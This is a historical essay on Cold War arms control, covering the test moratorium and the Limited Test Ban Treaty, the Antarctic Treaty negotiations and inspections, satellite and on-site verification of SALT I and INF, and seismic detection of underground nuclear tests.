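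Eisenhower agreed in August 1958 to halt nuclear testing from 31 October, and both sides hurried to test before then. The Soviets carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more in the first days of November, after the halt was due to begin. Eisenhower kept to the halt anyway. The moratorium lasted almost three years, into Kennedy's presidency, without a treaty or inspectors. In April 1961 American intelligence concluded that the Soviets had probably not cheated, because being caught would have done them too much political damage.

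Yet the moratorium did not lead to the permanent ban that both governments said they wanted. They could not agree on how many inspections were needed to catch underground tests, although by spring 1960 they had narrowed their differences considerably. Then the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and hopes of settling the matter at a Paris summit disappeared. In June 1961 Khrushchev met the new president, John F. Kennedy, in Vienna and threatened Western access to Berlin. On his return, Kennedy told congressional leaders that the question was how to end the talks "so that the Soviets would seem to be responsible." The Soviets announced on 30 August that they would resume testing, and exploded a bomb two days later. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

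*Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), a study for the American research organisation CNA, explains both the success and the collapse by three conditions. Rivals cooperate when neither expects to lose ground, when leaders care more about the distant future than about immediate gains, and when cheating is hard to hide. In 1958 American officials were divided about who would gain, hoped for a lasting ban and believed that instruments could detect cheating. By 1961 they feared secret Soviet tests and were mainly trying to avoid blame. McDonnell drew these conditions from only three cases, and largely from American records, so other explanations may fit as well, such as the pressure on Khrushchev from his own military to resume testing.

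The moratorium is awkward evidence for Osgood. A unilateral move did draw a response, even from a president who distrusted it, but the trust it created did not survive the shooting down of a plane and a quarrel over Berlin. A defender of GRIT could answer that Moscow chose the moment for its own advantage, and that neither side followed Osgood's rule of continuing concessions when relations worsened. That may be true, but it is hard to see how any government could keep making concessions during a crisis like the one over Berlin.

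### The summer of 1963

Kennedy made his own first move on 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington. He called for easing the Cold War and said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Khrushchev called it the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt." Within five days, according to the Clinton St. Quarterly, he ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days, the two governments had agreed on a "hotline" for emergency messages. The Soviets also refrained from testing in the atmosphere during the treaty negotiations.

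Those negotiations opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the American, British and Soviet governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19, after the Joint Chiefs of Staff had obtained promises of continued testing and better monitoring of the Soviets.

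The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this exchange "the Kennedy experiment" and thought it supported Osgood's theory. The exchange had slowed by autumn. Etzioni gave several reasons: the administration thought public hopes were running too high, West Germany was objecting bitterly, and an election year was approaching. The Soviets had also begun to make offers of their own, and Washington feared losing control of the process. West Germany complained that the agreements might raise East Germany's standing and so make reunification less likely, according to Time's *Cold War*.

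Bunn thinks Etzioni stopped looking too soon, because reciprocal steps continued under President Lyndon Johnson. He cites cuts in defence budgets, troops in central Europe and the production of nuclear material for weapons. Even so, the Clinton St. Quarterly, which favours GRIT, admits that in the early gestures neither side gave up anything that would limit its future options.

In his mid-1960s essay *Unilateral Initiatives*, the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz credited unilateral moves with some real successes, including the test ban. But he warned that their advocates treated the Cold War as a misunderstanding, when it also rested on national interests, habits of mind and jobs in arms factories. The West German objections support his warning, since a first move can reassure a rival's leader and still alarm allies and domestic voters.

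### Did the first move cause the treaty?

Little evidence suggests that Kennedy was following Osgood. Bundy, his national security adviser, later said that he had not heard of GRIT at the time and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book, and Bidgood found it listed twice in Kennedy's papers, once as a gift from a man in Michigan. The listings show that the book reached the White House, but not that Kennedy read it. Because a strategy can work for someone who has never heard of it, whether Kennedy knew of GRIT matters less than the order of events.

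That order is less favourable to GRIT than the usual account. Kennedy announced in the same speech that he, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had already agreed to hold talks in Moscow, and the three had been exchanging secret messages before that. The United States had finished its last series of atmospheric tests the previous November, so it gave up little by promising to hold off. By Kydd's reasoning, a hostile president could have made the same promise.

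The larger concession came from Khrushchev. Washington first proposed a ban that exempted underground tests in April 1959. He rejected it as "deceptive to the world" and kept rejecting it until the late spring of 1963. One reason, according to James Goodby's essay for the Hoover Institution, was that Moscow thought the Americans and British would have a technical advantage in underground testing. The treaty therefore looks more like Soviet acceptance of an old Western offer than a reply to a new American gesture, and the main question is why Khrushchev changed his mind.

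The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 does not by itself explain why Khrushchev accepted in the summer of 1963 what he had still refused that spring. The crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war and made both more interested in a test ban, so it may well have been necessary. But the talks that followed failed over inspections, as the earlier ones had, and the treaty came about nine months after the crisis.

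The quarrel between Moscow and Beijing fits the timing better. During the test ban talks in July, Soviet leaders were also meeting a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping, which attacked Soviet policy on a range of issues. W. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as the one country refusing to cooperate, though this was an American's guess about a Soviet leader. Kennedy was worried about China's nuclear programme and told Harriman to find out whether Moscow might join the United States in acting against it. Khrushchev did not take up the hint, and he argued that the Chinese would be "more restrained" once they had the bomb. So he probably wanted a political advantage over Beijing more than he wanted to stop its weapons.

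Fear of fallout explains which tests the treaty banned better than it explains when the treaty was signed. The three nuclear powers set off 231 bombs in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and fallout from one American test in 1954 reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Public anger gave leaders a reason to stop the tests that spread radioactive dust. But that anger had been strong for years, and it did not stop the Soviet Union or the United States from resuming atmospheric testing in 1961 and 1962.

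These pressures might have produced a treaty even without the speech. Wenger and Gerber (1999), in *John F. Kennedy and the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, emphasise that Kennedy had pursued a test ban since his first days in office. The speech probably made it easier for Khrushchev to accept a treaty at that moment, by letting him treat it as a response to a friendlier America. That effect is smaller than Osgood hoped for, but still useful.

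The treaty lasted, whereas the moratorium had not, largely because it left out underground tests. Atmospheric tests are easy to detect from abroad, so neither government had to trust the other or admit inspectors. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", which illustrates the trade-off between transparency and security. Both militaries could also continue testing underground.

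Critics thought that exemption made the agreement nearly worthless as arms control. An essay in The New York Review of Books (1970) called it the outstanding example of a "theater of delusion" because it seemed to promise control of nuclear weapons while the arms race went on. The superpowers kept testing underground for nearly three more decades, and China and France, which never signed, continued testing in the atmosphere. But the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union never tested in the atmosphere again, and the fallout from their tests stopped.

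## The Antarctic Treaty: the negotiating record

In 1959 the Soviet government signed the Antarctic Treaty, which let American observers enter any Soviet station in Antarctica at any time. The test ban of 1963, by contrast, included no inspectors on Soviet territory. The Antarctic Treaty was the first arms control agreement of the Cold War, and declassified American papers show in some detail how twelve governments reached it.

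### Claims and fears

Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway all claimed parts of Antarctica. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped on the peninsula nearest South America, where British and Argentine parties clashed at Hope Bay in 1952. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims and recognised none, but each reserved the right to make its own later. *National Interests and Claims in the Antarctic*, a 1964 article in the journal *Arctic*, describes how countries also disputed who discovered the continent. The British credited Edward Bransfield, the Americans a sealing captain, Nathaniel Palmer, and the Soviets a Russian admiral, Fabian von Bellingshausen, all for voyages of 1819–20.

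In 1948 the United States tried to settle sovereignty over Antarctica by putting the continent under international control that excluded the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union protested formally in 1950, according to the CIA, and the United States dropped the idea.

By the late 1950s each side was accusing the other of planning to use Antarctica for military purposes. In June 1959 an American trade magazine ran an article called "Red threat from Antarctica", and that October *The New York Times* warned that the Soviets could use launching pads there to blackmail the whole southern hemisphere. Soviet writers worried about "western imperialists". The historian Peter Beck, in *Fifty years on*, points out that much of this was unrealistic because the missiles and submarines of the time had too short a range and the conditions were too harsh. He argues that governments mostly wanted to deny Antarctica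 to their rivals and had little interest in putting weapons there themselves.

If Beck is right, the superpowers were in something like the assurance game, in which a country builds bases only if it expects its rival to. That would have made an agreement much easier to keep than a ban on hydrogen bombs, weapons both sides badly wanted.

Countries further south had a more immediate reason to worry. Australians and New Zealanders raised the danger with Harold Macmillan when he visited in February 1958. An Indian telegram published by the Wilson Center (1956) shows that India tried in 1956 to bring Antarctica before the United Nations, partly out of concern about atomic explosions.

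### Scientists arrive first

The International Geophysical Year (IGY) was a programme of coordinated research on the Earth and its atmosphere that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Twelve countries sent scientists to Antarctica for it, and the same twelve later negotiated the treaty.

Governments had agreed that work done for the IGY would have no political implications. This promise affected American policy because officials were then preparing a territorial claim. A 1957 policy draft in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955–1957* recommended waiting until the IGY ended unless Moscow made a claim first, since an early claim might wreck IGY cooperation, including with the Soviets. Eisenhower doubted that the United States would need permanent stations in Antarctica, according to the *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security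 Council* (1957).

But the Soviets showed no sign of leaving. The CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* called their effort "impressive in size" and described science as one of its main purposes. In November 1958 the CIA expected the Soviet network to grow to eight or nine stations. The IGY had shown that the rivals could work side by side in Antarctica, but it had also given the Soviets a lasting presence there.

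### Keeping the Soviets out, or letting them in

American officials first had to decide whether Moscow should have any say. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) records that diplomats asked that January whether the Soviet Union could be "better controlled in or out" of an international regime. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, complained that the Navy was spending heavily on bases in a sector claimed by New Zealand and might be building on someone else's land. He suggested that the United States, Australia and New Zealand claim their areas together.

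The National Security Council (1958) took up the question on 6 March. The Joint Chiefs wanted to exclude the Soviets and to claim territory as soon as possible, even in sectors that other countries claimed. The Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, said he had started with the same opinion but had changed his mind because the other countries would not support exclusion and he saw no way to push the Soviets out without force. He now thought a demilitarised continent would give the United States what it legitimately wanted.

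Eisenhower put Dulles's point about force to Burke, who was speaking for the Joint Chiefs. Burke replied that he doubted bases in Antarctica were practicable, which somewhat weakened his case for keeping the Soviets away. Donald Quarles, the acting Secretary of Defense, said everyone would like to exclude the Soviets but agreed that it couldn't be done. He insisted, though, that any agreement with Moscow must be enforceable.

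By 1958 Paul Daniels, the State Department's adviser on Antarctica, had drafted a joint regime and sounded out several of the claimant countries. This gave Eisenhower a third option, which Truman had lacked in 1949 because nobody had prepared a mutual pledge on the hydrogen bomb for him to consider. Eisenhower approved Daniels's plan over the Joint Chiefs' objections and in early May invited the other eleven governments to negotiate.

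### The bargaining

The twelve governments held some sixty secret meetings in the United States before the formal conference, according to Paul Berkman, whose essay appears alongside Beck's. By the spring of 1959 the Soviet position was softening. Ambassador Mikhail Menshikov invited Daniels to lunch on 11 May, and Daniels recorded their conversation in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959). Menshikov foresaw no major difficulty about inspection, and the two sides had already discussed dropping any limit on the number of observers. Daniels noted that the Soviets were "obviously impressed" by how similar the two countries' positions on claims were. Neither had made a claim, and both wanted to keep the right to do so.

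After two more meetings that week, Daniels thought only two disagreements with the Soviets remained, over which countries could join later and how to settle disputes. Washington wanted to keep out communist governments it did not recognise, and the final treaty let any member of the United Nations join but admitted others only if the existing parties agreed. Washington also wanted the International Court of Justice to have compulsory jurisdiction over disputes, but the treaty sends a dispute to the court only if every country involved consents. So Washington got most of what it wanted on membership and the Soviets got most of what they wanted on disputes, although the papers do not record an explicit trade.

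The conference opened in Washington on 15 October 1959. The *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State* listed the terms without which the American delegates would not sign. These included peaceful use, a right for the United States to inspect all activities, and a freeze on claims. The Soviet Union and all seven claimant states also had to sign. Neither this list nor a second list of terms that the Americans considered desirable included a ban on nuclear explosions.

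On the second day, France's representative wanted to delete a clause that let a country sign without recognising anyone's claims. The Americans told him that they considered the clause essential, as Herman Phleger reported in his *Memorandum From the Head of the U.S. Delegation to the Conference* (1959). The final text includes the clause.

### The nuclear ban

All sides agreed early on that nobody should test weapons in Antarctica. They disagreed about nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as engineering or research. Moore (2008), in *Particular generalisation*, argues that the United States at first opposed a ban because it hoped to keep the right to conduct nuclear tests there, and that its Antarctic policy was less enlightened than people often suppose.

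In early November Australia and Argentina proposed a compromise that would have allowed non-military nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste after notice and consultation. Phleger's *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica* records the delegations' positions. The Soviets wanted to remove the exception, which they thought would undermine the rule of peaceful use and complicate inspection. Argentina preferred a total ban and had offered the compromise only as a fallback. Chile also wanted to prohibit all nuclear testing. New Zealand ranked four solutions, with a complete ban first and the compromise third.

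The Soviets added that they could accept a treaty with no article on the subject. So a ban was probably not a condition of Soviet agreement, and the steadiest pressure for one came from the southern countries, which were closest to any fallout. Moore attributes the ban partly to the anti-nuclear movement of the period. Phleger's memorandum records only what governments argued, but voters in several of those countries were frightened of fallout. The Americans could also give way easily, since they had stopped all testing a year earlier.

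Article V prohibits all nuclear explosions in Antarctica. If all the countries with a vote under the treaty join a wider agreement on nuclear energy, the rules of that agreement will apply there. That left the United States a way to reopen the question of peaceful explosions, but only with the consent of everyone who had opposed them.

### How the treaty works

The twelve governments signed the treaty on 1 December 1959, and it took effect in June 1961. The National Archives of Australia's *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) contains the text. The treaty covers everything south of 60° South and depends on four provisions.

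Article I reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and prohibits military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. It allows soldiers and military equipment if they support research or other peaceful work, because several countries, including the United States, relied on their armed forces for transport. Article VI does not affect any country's rights on the high seas, so the treaty does not keep warships out of the surrounding ocean.

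Article IV leaves territorial claims unsettled. Signing the treaty does not require a country to give up its claim or its grounds for making one, or to recognise another country's claim. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new one. Argentina, Chile and Britain could therefore each tell voters that they had conceded nothing. The article also removed much of the reason to race, because a new station no longer counted as evidence of ownership.

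Article V contains the nuclear ban, and Article VII provides for inspection. Countries with a vote may send observers to any station, installation or piece of equipment at any time, and to ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading. They may also inspect from the air. Each country appoints its own observers, who answer only to its courts. The United States had insisted on separate appointments because inspecting alongside other countries had been difficult during the Korean War. Governments must also announce their expeditions, stations and military personnel in advance.

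The treaty has no end date, though many people thought it would expire after thirty years. Daniels himself wrote in 1973 that it would remain in effect for thirty years, and TIME had reported thirty-four. After thirty years any country with a vote could ask for a conference to review the treaty, but when that right took effect in 1991 the governments issued a declaration celebrating the treaty instead.

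### Inspections since 1963

America's allies New Zealand, Australia and Britain made the first inspections, visiting American stations in 1963. The United States followed in January 1964 with two groups of observers, one visiting Argentine, British and Chilean stations and the other French, New Zealand and Soviet ones, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The order was sensible, since it made visits routine before anyone inspected a Soviet station. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the American observers to remember that every country in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative.

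The first Soviet station the U.S. observers visited was Vostok, 706 miles from the American base at McMurdo. *U.S. Observers Visit Mirny*, in Papers Past, reports that they arrived on a plane also carrying Navy construction crews and parts for a 130-foot antenna, which the Americans were to build at Vostok for a joint study of cosmic rays. They then went on to Mirny, another Soviet station. Because the visits were so friendly, they provide little evidence of how the inspection system would cope with a government that had something to hide.

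William Muntean, who led an American inspection in 2020, reviewed the record in *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, published in 2024 by CSIS, a Washington research institute. He counted 60 inspections since the treaty took effect, 17 of them American. Russia carried out two jointly with the United States in 2012, and China has carried out two since it gained a vote in 1985. Claimant countries mostly inspect the areas they claim, perhaps as much to monitor that territory as to check compliance.

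In 2020 Muntean's team gave the first station about 36 hours' notice and visited South Korean and Italian stations and a Chinese one still under construction. The inspectors had access to every part of the stations and found no weapons or military equipment. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections*, Australian observers that season visited several places never inspected before and made the first ground inspection of Molodezhnaya, a Soviet-built station, since 1983.

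That 37-year gap is one sign of how limited the checking is. Press and McGee (2026) write in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* that many stations are rarely inspected and some never have been, mainly because travel is so difficult and expensive. Advance reporting has also weakened. In 2023, only 10 of the 29 voting countries had filed a report for each of the previous ten years, and China had filed none from 2017 to 2022. Almost no country reports its military personnel and equipment, although the treaty requires it.

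Inspectors now also look for dual-use equipment, which is harder to judge than a missile base. A ground station that receives scientific data from satellites can also serve a navy. China's stations are important to its rivalry with the United States in space, according to OSW's *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), a commentary from a Polish state research centre. An inspector can confirm that a dish exists, but not everything it is for. Governments have responded mainly by publishing more. After Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea pressed for more openness, the treaty governments released the minutes of their 2026 meeting in Hiroshima in record time, as Walters (2026) reported in *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks*.

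### Was it easy because little was at stake?

Sceptics say that the superpowers gave up something neither of them wanted. TIME wrote in December 1959 that Antarctica had no military bases to remove and far more penguins than people. American records support this view. Burke doubted that bases there were feasible, Dulles said everyone agreed that military use was unlikely in the near future, and Eisenhower had not expected to keep permanent stations. John Heap, who worked on Antarctica at the British Foreign Office for nearly thirty years, later wrote that the parties to the treaty "gained little from it" and signed for fear of what they would lose without it.

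Low stakes also explain why Moscow accepted inspectors. Inspections there posed little risk to Soviet security, because a visitor to Vostok learned nothing about Soviet missile sites or bomber numbers.

But Antarctica had mattered just as little in 1948, when the American plan failed. By 1959 the Soviets had stations on the continent and a seat at the talks, scientists had cooperated for eighteen months, and the negotiators had found a formula that let countries keep their territorial claims. The timing also helped, because Khrushchev had visited the United States that September and the governments signed the treaty five months before the U-2 affair.

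Dulles compared Antarctica to Alaska, which had seemed of little use when the United States bought it, and expected that it might have considerable military value in twenty or twenty-five years. A government that expects this has good reason to settle early, while it has nothing to give up. The two sides negotiated limits on anti-satellite weapons only after both had spacecraft they cared about, and those talks failed. The sceptics are right that the Antarctic agreement was easy, but that was partly because the governments acted before Antarctica became valuable.

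### A precedent for inspection

The negotiators hoped the treaty would make harder agreements possible. Phleger told the Senate that the inspections would provide practical experience for treaties on nuclear testing, surprise attack and disarmament. The Soviet embassy called the treaty a good example for other regions, and Australia's ambassador suggested applying it to outer space.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes and prohibits bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests there, in nearly the same words as the Antarctic Treaty and with the same exception for military personnel engaged in research. It goes further on sovereignty and rules out national claims. Stations on the Moon must be open to other countries' representatives, but only with reasonable notice and on a reciprocal basis. No country has yet built such a station. In orbit,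 where satellites were already valuable to the American and Soviet militaries, the treaty bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and gives no country a right to inspect.

Press and McGee write that the Antarctic inspections also paved the way for those in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They offer no evidence that the treaty's negotiators drew on the Antarctic inspections. Twenty-eight years is a long time for a precedent to take effect, and this one had not helped in the test ban talks.

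The Seabed Treaty of 1971 shows most clearly the limits of the Antarctic precedent. In 1969 the Soviets proposed to ban all military use of the ocean floor beyond coastal waters and to open every installation there to inspection. This time the Americans objected, because they relied on seabed listening devices to track Soviet submarines. The final treaty bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the seabed. Countries may observe each other's activities there but have no right to enter installations.

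## Nuclear limits and how compliance was checked

Missile sites and test ranges, unlike the Antarctic stations, held secrets that both superpowers wanted to protect. A 1951 CIA study, quoted by Coe and Vaynman, had already identified the transparency–security trade-off. Over the next four decades the two governments nevertheless limited long-range missiles, abolished a class of shorter-range ones and capped the size of underground nuclear tests. Negotiating records and field trials show how they checked compliance, and offer evidence on whether better checking made agreement possible or governments found ways to check once they wanted to agree.

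### The freeze that failed

In January 1964 President Johnson proposed that the two superpowers explore a "verified freeze" on their long-range nuclear missiles and bombers and on their missile defences, but his officials had not agreed on how to verify one. *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2025), an internal history that the agency's staff compiled mostly in 1968, describes a long dispute in which the agency was more willing than the CIA or the Defense Department to rely on intelligence alone. In June senior officials still disagreed about aerial surveillance, limits on prototypes and even which systems counted as missile defences, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Actions*. They decided not to control guidance systems or re-entry vehicles, the casings that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. Inspecting re-entry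 vehicles might have revealed too much about American warheads.

The Americans presented their inspection plan in Geneva that August. It did not require a count of existing stocks, which Moscow had refused before, but the Soviets still found it excessive. Their ambassador hinted in private that some arrangement without inspections might be possible, but offered nothing specific. In earlier talks the Soviets had been willing to let inspectors visit declared factories and watch the destruction of weapons, but not search for anything undeclared. A 1963 ACDA paper, cited by Coe and Vaynman, attributed this refusal mainly to fear that inspectors would find targets for an American first strike. Revealing missile locations is most dangerous for a country that has few missiles.

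Moscow also had an objection that no inspection plan could meet. A freeze in 1964 would have preserved a large American lead, and ACDA concluded that the Soviets would not accept any measure that did so. A senior American official later told the journalist John Newhouse that checking stocks by inspection was no more acceptable to Washington than to Moscow. The freeze was therefore probably not a third option, since the Soviets did not want the limit and neither side wanted the inspections needed to check it.

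### What satellites changed

The first successful mission of CORONA, an American spy satellite program, returned its film to Earth in August 1960. CORONA photographed huge areas in coarse detail, and from 1963 a second type of satellite, GAMBIT, took close-up pictures of selected targets. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, by 1968 American analysts were confident enough to report that the Soviets had established no new complex of intercontinental missiles in the past year. They reasoned that CORONA would have photographed one.

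This made a closed deal possible, as long as it limited things a camera could see. A missile can be hidden in a shed, but its silo is a large hole that takes a long time to dig and cannot be moved. The 1964 plan had concentrated on missiles, but SALT I, the pair of agreements that Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972, limited launchers. Each side checked compliance with its own satellites and other instruments, and promised not to interfere with the other's.

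Satellites also affected what the negotiators left out. Both countries were working on MIRVs, groups of warheads that one missile releases towards separate targets, and a ban on testing them would have slowed the race considerably. But a MIRV test releases several objects in space, and so did American spy satellites when they dropped their film capsules. The new HEXAGON satellite would carry four capsules. In 1969 Colonel Lew Allen, of the office that ran the satellites, examined the signs that might distinguish a warhead from a film capsule, including weight, air drag and the time and place of release. He found none that would support a precise, checkable ban. A ban also faced other obstacles, since Johnson's officials had already decided in August 1968 that American MIRV tests should go ahead on schedule, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the weapon.

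Satellites alone cannot explain why the two sides agreed in 1972 and not in 1964. CORONA had been flying for more than three years when Johnson proposed the freeze, and ACDA's history describes American intelligence on Soviet missiles at that time as excellent. According to a 1977 paper released by the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), some American arms controllers began to argue in 1965 that governments could check limits on launchers without inspections. By January 1967 Johnson was proposing talks to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, on a balance of forces that each side would verify as far as possible by "national means". The Joint Chiefs and the CIA still had reservations that March.

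Over the same years the Soviets were catching up. In early 1967 their foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, complained that American talk of "stability" was an excuse for preserving the existing balance. A few weeks later ACDA's deputy director, Adrian Fisher, told colleagues that a freeze would leave the United States with a clear lead in intercontinental missiles. By 1972 the Soviets had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the Americans, so a freeze would no longer leave them behind. Coe and Vaynman, who credit the satellites with SALT I, mention the Soviet disadvantage of 1964 only in a footnote. But the satellites improved as the Soviet missile force grew, so comparing the two negotiations cannot show which mattered more.

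The Soviets also had to accept satellite surveillance. In 1960 their spokesmen called spying by satellite unlawful. Three years later Khrushchev remarked that both sides could now photograph each other, and by 1970 Soviet negotiators wanted to protect their own satellites.

### Missiles that could move

Satellites could not check limits on medium-range missiles in Europe, because the Soviet SS-20 travelled on a mobile launcher that could change position at night. The SS-20 threatened cities and bases across Western Europe, and the American Pershing II could reach Soviet targets with little warning. Both sides had reason to want these weapons gone, but they would need inspectors to verify a ban.

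Coe and Vaynman divide the talks into two rounds. In the first, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", with almost unrestricted access to any missile-related site. The Soviets refused because they expected inspectors to discover the strengths and weaknesses of their other weapons. The Americans risked little by proposing this as long as they expected a refusal. American officials sometimes offered inspections they would not have accepted themselves, to look more reasonable than the Soviets.

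Once a treaty seemed likely, American officials had to consider what Soviet inspectors in American factories might learn about stealth aircraft, radar and manufacturing methods. Critics within the government called the American plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have entitled the Soviets to inspect a Kellogg's cereal plant. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspection. General William Burns, who headed ACDA, told Congress in 1988 that inspection on such terms would have put national security at risk unnecessarily. Coe and Vaynman treat this reassessment as the dividing line between the two rounds, but much of the press coverage they cite dates from 1987, the year of the treaty, so the Americans seem to have taken the risks of their proposal seriously only when the Soviets might accept it.

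The replacement, which the Americans worked out from 1986, gave inspectors continuous access to the gates of one missile factory on each side. The Soviet factory produced both the banned SS-20 and the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two looked alike from outside and had the same first stage, but their second stages differed in size. Inspectors could have told them apart by opening every canister, but that would have exposed the SS-25 in detail. Engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, instead developed a portal with a type of X-ray scanner that measured the second stage through the closed canister. The inspectors learned whether the missile was the banned type and very little else. After the treaty took effect, the Soviets complained that the scanner's images covered several centimetres more than the two sides had agreed.

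Inspectors also checked each side's declared numbers, watched missiles being destroyed and made visits at short notice. American officials accepted the risk that the Soviets could still hide some missiles, and they did not try to track the warheads. An official told the Senate in 1988 that verifying the destruction of warheads would have been too intrusive, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026).

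On the Soviet side the change was mainly political. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, argued against letting foreigners inspect Soviet divisions in Europe because they would "see all that shame", meaning the units' disorganisation. The politicians outvoted him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that the military had resisted inspection mostly to hide its inadequacies. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since March 1985, could use inspectors to see what his generals were doing.

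By 1987 the Soviets were offering more inspection than Washington wanted, including access to factories. Some of these offers were probably bluffs. In the last weeks before the two leaders signed the INF Treaty that December, one of the hardest disputes was over American sites that Washington wanted to keep closed to Soviet inspectors.

### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

No camera could check a limit on underground tests. The evidence had to come from seismographs, instruments that record the shaking of the ground.

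An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so it produces strong compression waves, which arrive first, and fairly weak surface waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces stronger sideways shaking and surface waves. Seismologists compare the compression and surface waves to tell explosions from earthquakes. They also work out where the event took place and how deep it was, which can rule out a nuclear test because many earthquakes begin deeper than anyone can drill. Comparing the waves works well for large events, but the surface waves from a small one may disappear into background noise.

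Higher frequencies help detect small explosions. On 14 September 1979, instruments in Norway recorded a distant earthquake and a half-kiloton Soviet test within about a minute of each other. The earthquake dominated the record between 1.2 and 3.2 vibrations a second, but the test stood out as a tall spike between 3.2 and 5.2.

Estimating the size of an explosion is harder than detecting one. The usual formula is

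$$m = a + b\log_{10}Y$$

where $m$ is the seismic magnitude, $Y$ is the yield in kilotons, $b$ is roughly 0.75 and $a$ depends on the rock. A tenfold increase in yield therefore raises the magnitude by only about 0.75, and a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, give a margin of 0.4 either way for the readings of the late 1950s. An error of that size changes the estimated yield by a factor of 3.4, so a 150-kiloton test could look like 44 kilotons or 510. Averaging many stations reduces this error, but not a mistake in $a$. The hard rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries waves better than the rock under Nevada, and anyone who applied a Nevada value to a Soviet test would overestimate its size.

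American policymakers learned these lessons painfully as they pursued a test ban. In 1958 experts from both sides met in Geneva and agreed on a control system. American scientists then lowered their estimate of the magnitude of Rainier, an underground test of 1957, from 4.25 to 4.1. Earthquakes are about ten times more common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so the revision meant that around 40% more of them would be at least as strong as a test of Rainier's size. Hans Bethe's panel, whose appraisal had guided the first American position, did not include a seismologist.

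Then the physicist Albert Latter pointed out that a country could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a very large cavern. In an ordinary underground test, the blast crushes the surrounding rock. In a big enough cavern, the pressure on the walls is low enough that the rock springs back, and less energy escapes as seismic waves. Opponents of a test ban claimed that the signal would shrink 300-fold, making a 30-kiloton explosion look like a 0.1-kiloton one. Bethe wanted a ban but agreed that Latter's theory was correct. But when the United States tried the method in 1966, in a cavity in a Mississippi salt dome, the signal shrank only about 70-fold. A cheater would also have to dig an enormous cavern without anyone noticing. Von Hippel and his co-authors call the 300-fold claim exaggerated, and Jacobson and Stein judged in 1966 that further experiments had answered the charge that the Geneva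 experts were too optimistic.

### Three inspections or seven

Seismographs would always record some tremors that could be either earthquakes or nuclear tests, and the Americans wanted to send inspectors to a number of these each year. In 1958 they asked for 20 visits a year. When the new data raised the expected number of doubtful tremors, they proposed in 1960 to ban only tests above magnitude 4.75, the level at which they thought 20 visits would be enough. They dropped that threshold in 1962.

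After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year as a political concession. He said the American ambassador Arthur Dean had privately suggested that number, but Kennedy denied this. In April 1963 the Americans and British asked for seven inspections and seven automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil, an idea that came from the Pugwash scientists. The Soviets would accept no more than three of either. *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (von Hippel, 2025) puts the American demand at eight or more, which suggests how much the figure changed.

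A hypothetical example shows how much the difference between seven and three inspections a year mattered. Suppose seismographs recorded 70 tremors a year that might have been nuclear tests, and inspectors chose among them at random. Seven visits would give a 10% chance of finding a single hidden test, and three visits a 4% chance. If the cheater carried out five tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 42% and 20%. The difference was worth arguing about, but the number of ambiguous tremors also mattered, and better instruments could reduce it. Bargaining only over the number of inspections obscured this trade-off. Jacobson and Stein make the related point that a larger network of stations could have made up for fewer inspections.

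Khrushchev withdrew his offer in the summer of 1963, when the three governments settled for a treaty that did not cover underground tests. Moscow later supported a complete ban but maintained that each country's own seismographs could verify it without inspections, according to another part of the agency's history (ACDA, 2025).

### American seismographs in Kazakhstan

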